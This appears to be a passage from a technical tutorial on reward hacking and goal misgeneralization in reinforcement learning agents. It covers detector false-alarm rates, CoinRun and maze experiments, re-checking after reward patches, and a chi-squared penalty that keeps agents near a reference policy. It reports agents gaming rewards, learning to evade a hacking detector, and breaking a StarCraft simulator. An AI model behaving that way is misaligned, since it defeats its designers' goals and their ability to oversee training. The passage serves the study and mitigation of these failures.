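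At those rates, 1,000 episodes would include 213 hacks. The detector would find 174 of them, miss 39 and raise about 48 false alarms among the other 787 episodes, a false-alarm rate of 6%. If the designer then repaired the reward so that only 2% of episodes were hacks, the detector would, at the same rates, find 16 of the 20 hacks and raise about 60 false alarms, so only about one alarm in five would be real. Shihab and colleagues estimate that a stricter threshold could make 85 to 90% of alarms correct but reduce the share of hacks caught to between 65 and 70%.

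These results call for caution because Shihab and colleagues give the same two rates for a combination of six detectors, each for a different kind of hacking, so it isn't clear how much the stress test contributes alone. The detectors did worst on reward tampering, catching about 75% of it. The approach also needs a well-defined true objective to compare with. Shihab and colleagues report that tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward carries over directly from games to language models, whereas the stress test's changes have to be designed again for each field. The plot of the two curves is therefore the check to set up first.

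Acting on the alarms reduced hacking in the games and robot tasks by 54.6%, but also lowered performance by 9.1%. Shihab and colleagues expect worse results in real use, partly because agents can learn to evade a detector. Uesato and colleagues saw this when their agent learned to push the blocks a little at a time. Using a detector to decide when a person should look is safer than making it part of the reward.

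### Changing the levels after training

An agent can pass all of these checks and still have learned the wrong thing. In CoinRun, a platform game, the player starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right. The agent is rewarded for reaching the coin, which is what the designer wants. In 2021, researchers trained an agent on this game and then moved the coin to random places that it could still reach. The agent dodged the enemies as well as before and ran to the end of the level, usually collecting the coin only if it ran into it by chance.

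In every training level, "get the coin" and "run to the right" led to the same place and earned the same reward, so nothing in training could distinguish them. Scripted players would not have revealed the problem, since the reward function was correct, and neither would the plot, since the agent did collect the coins.

Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*: in a new situation the agent keeps its skills but uses them for a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. It differs from reward hacking in that the agent earns less reward by it, not more. The same group found it in other games:

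- An agent that had always found a piece of cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow gem had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went for the star.
- An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

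The gem agent's training didn't determine whether colour or shape mattered, so its behaviour wasn't exactly a mistake. A designer who cares which one the agent follows has to include training levels where colour and shape point to different objects.

The researchers then trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in as few as 2% of levels cut the share of games in which the agent ran past the coin to roughly a third. Moving the coin in more levels reduced the share further, but the agents then died or got stuck more often, perhaps because looking for a coin is harder than running to the right.

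The researchers also looked inside the network. An earlier analysis of a CoinRun agent on ordinary levels had suggested that the agent valued the coin, but when they put that agent into the altered levels, it ignored the coin too. In their own agent, the network's estimate of future reward rose far more as the agent approached the wall at the end than when it came near the coin. Inspecting an agent only on its training levels can therefore point to the wrong goal.

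A designer can test for goal misgeneralization by listing the things that always occur together in training and separating them one at a time. In the invented dungeon, the lamp might always lie in the last room, or always beside a staircase. A few test levels with the lamp somewhere else would show whether the agent had learned to look for the lamp, the last room or the staircase. If the agent doesn't look for the lamp, the remedy is to change the training levels and leave the reward as it is.

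### Starting again after a patch

When a check fails and the designer changes the reward, the earlier checks no longer count. For example, after the StarCraft team closed the exploit in which agents let enemy shields regrow, the agents broke the simulator, as Dharna and colleagues report.

Closing an exploit that earns the highest return moves the agent to the behaviour with the next-highest return, which may be intended play or another exploit. The dungeon table shows a mild case, where removing the survival reward made standing still worthless but left the nest with the highest return. A patch can also remove useful behaviour, as when Pokémon Red agents without the healing reward stopped visiting Pokémon Centers.

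After a patch, the designer should go back to the scripted players and add one that performs the old exploit, to confirm that the exploit now scores less than intended play. The designer should keep these scripts, because a later change to the reward weights or the map can make an old exploit work again. Training then restarts from scratch, with the same plot and the same altered levels at the end. If the agent has broken the simulator, the designer also has to check that the independent measure didn't come from the broken part.

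### Keeping the agent near known behaviour

Each of these rounds requires a training run. Another approach is to keep the agent out of situations where nobody has checked the reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases such a method on a new definition of reward hacking, which compares the agent with a *reference policy*. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) explains that this policy represents the behaviour the designer had in mind when writing the reward. It could be the way people usually play.

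Under this definition, a reward function is a proxy if it correlates positively (r > 0) with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on that proxy gets a lower true return than the reference policy. In the motorway task from Pan and colleagues, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys as long as all cars drive roughly as people do. The correlation breaks down when cars park on the slip road, which human drivers rarely do.

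This definition is much less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues, under which almost every proxy is hackable. But whether an agent counts as hacking depends on the reference policy chosen. A NetHack agent that camps on the first level is hacking if the reference is an expert, but perhaps not if the reference presses random keys. Laidlaw and colleagues defend the threshold on practical grounds, arguing that if training produces a policy worse than the reference, the designer would have done better to use the reference.

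They also prove a lower limit on the true gain. Let P be the gain in proxy return over the reference and T the gain in true return, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy. Then

T ≥ (P − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the agent's mix of situations and actions has moved from the reference. With r = 0.6, P = 0.9 and χ² = 1, T is at least (0.9 − 0.8)/0.6, or about 0.17, so the true return must have risen. If the agent reaches the same P with χ² = 4, the lower bound is about −1.2, and the true return may have fallen. The theorem covers only agents that stay within situations and actions the reference policy sometimes produces.

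The limit suggests what to train on:

maximise J_proxy(π) − λ·√χ²

where the theory sets λ to √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, notes that the penalty holds the agent closest to the reference when the correlation is weak. At r = 0.6 the multiplier is 0.8, and at r = 0.95 it is 0.31.

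Developers of language models already use a penalty of this kind, but theirs compares the probabilities of actions and measures the difference with the KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues change both what is compared and how the difference is measured. In a long game, a small difference in actions can lead to a completely different situation. In their example, an insulin pump gives slightly less insulin each time, so its actions stay close to the reference while the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range.

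The χ² measure is also more sensitive to rare situations than the KL divergence. Suppose the reference boat spends 1% of its time in the lagoon and the agent spends half. If we count only whether the boat is in the lagoon, χ² is about 24 and the KL divergence about 1.6. If the reference boat's share is only 0.1%, χ² rises to about 249 and the KL divergence only to about 2.8.

The table gives the median true return over five training runs in each of four simulated tasks, where higher is better. Both penalties use χ².

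| Task | Reference policy | Proxy without a penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

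Training on the proxy without a penalty gave worse results than the reference in every task. With the full penalty, results were better than the reference in every task. The agent achieved about 85% of the gain from training on the true reward in traffic and insulin dosing, but only about 11% in pandemic policy. In a fifth task, training a language model on a learned reward, the χ² penalty did slightly better than the usual one (16.94 against 16.81, with the reference at 16.37).

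These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several values of λ for each penalty and reported the one with the best true return, which a designer can't do without measuring that return. The theoretical value of λ has the same problem because it depends on r, the correlation with the true reward. A designer can choose λ using an independent measure, but that measure then needs a fresh set of levels for the final test.

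The program can't calculate χ² directly, so it trains a second network to distinguish the agent's steps from the reference policy's, and penalizes the agent for steps that are typical only of the agent. Training the two networks in turn adds work, and the second network is another part that can fail. The penalty also lowers the reward for each further step, so an agent might get more total reward by ending the game early, unless the designer corrects for this as Kostrikov and colleagues did.

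The larger drawback is that the agent needs a good reference policy and can't go far beyond it. Recordings of human players could supply one for NetHack or Pokémon Red, but a new game has no recordings, and a reference that never leaves the first level would keep the agent there too. A tight penalty would also rule out some of the best play. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line in a pattern that players learn to use only on the third or fourth. Commentators at first suspected a mistake by the operator. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, as saying that the move won the game. A program held close to human play would have been very unlikely to make that move.
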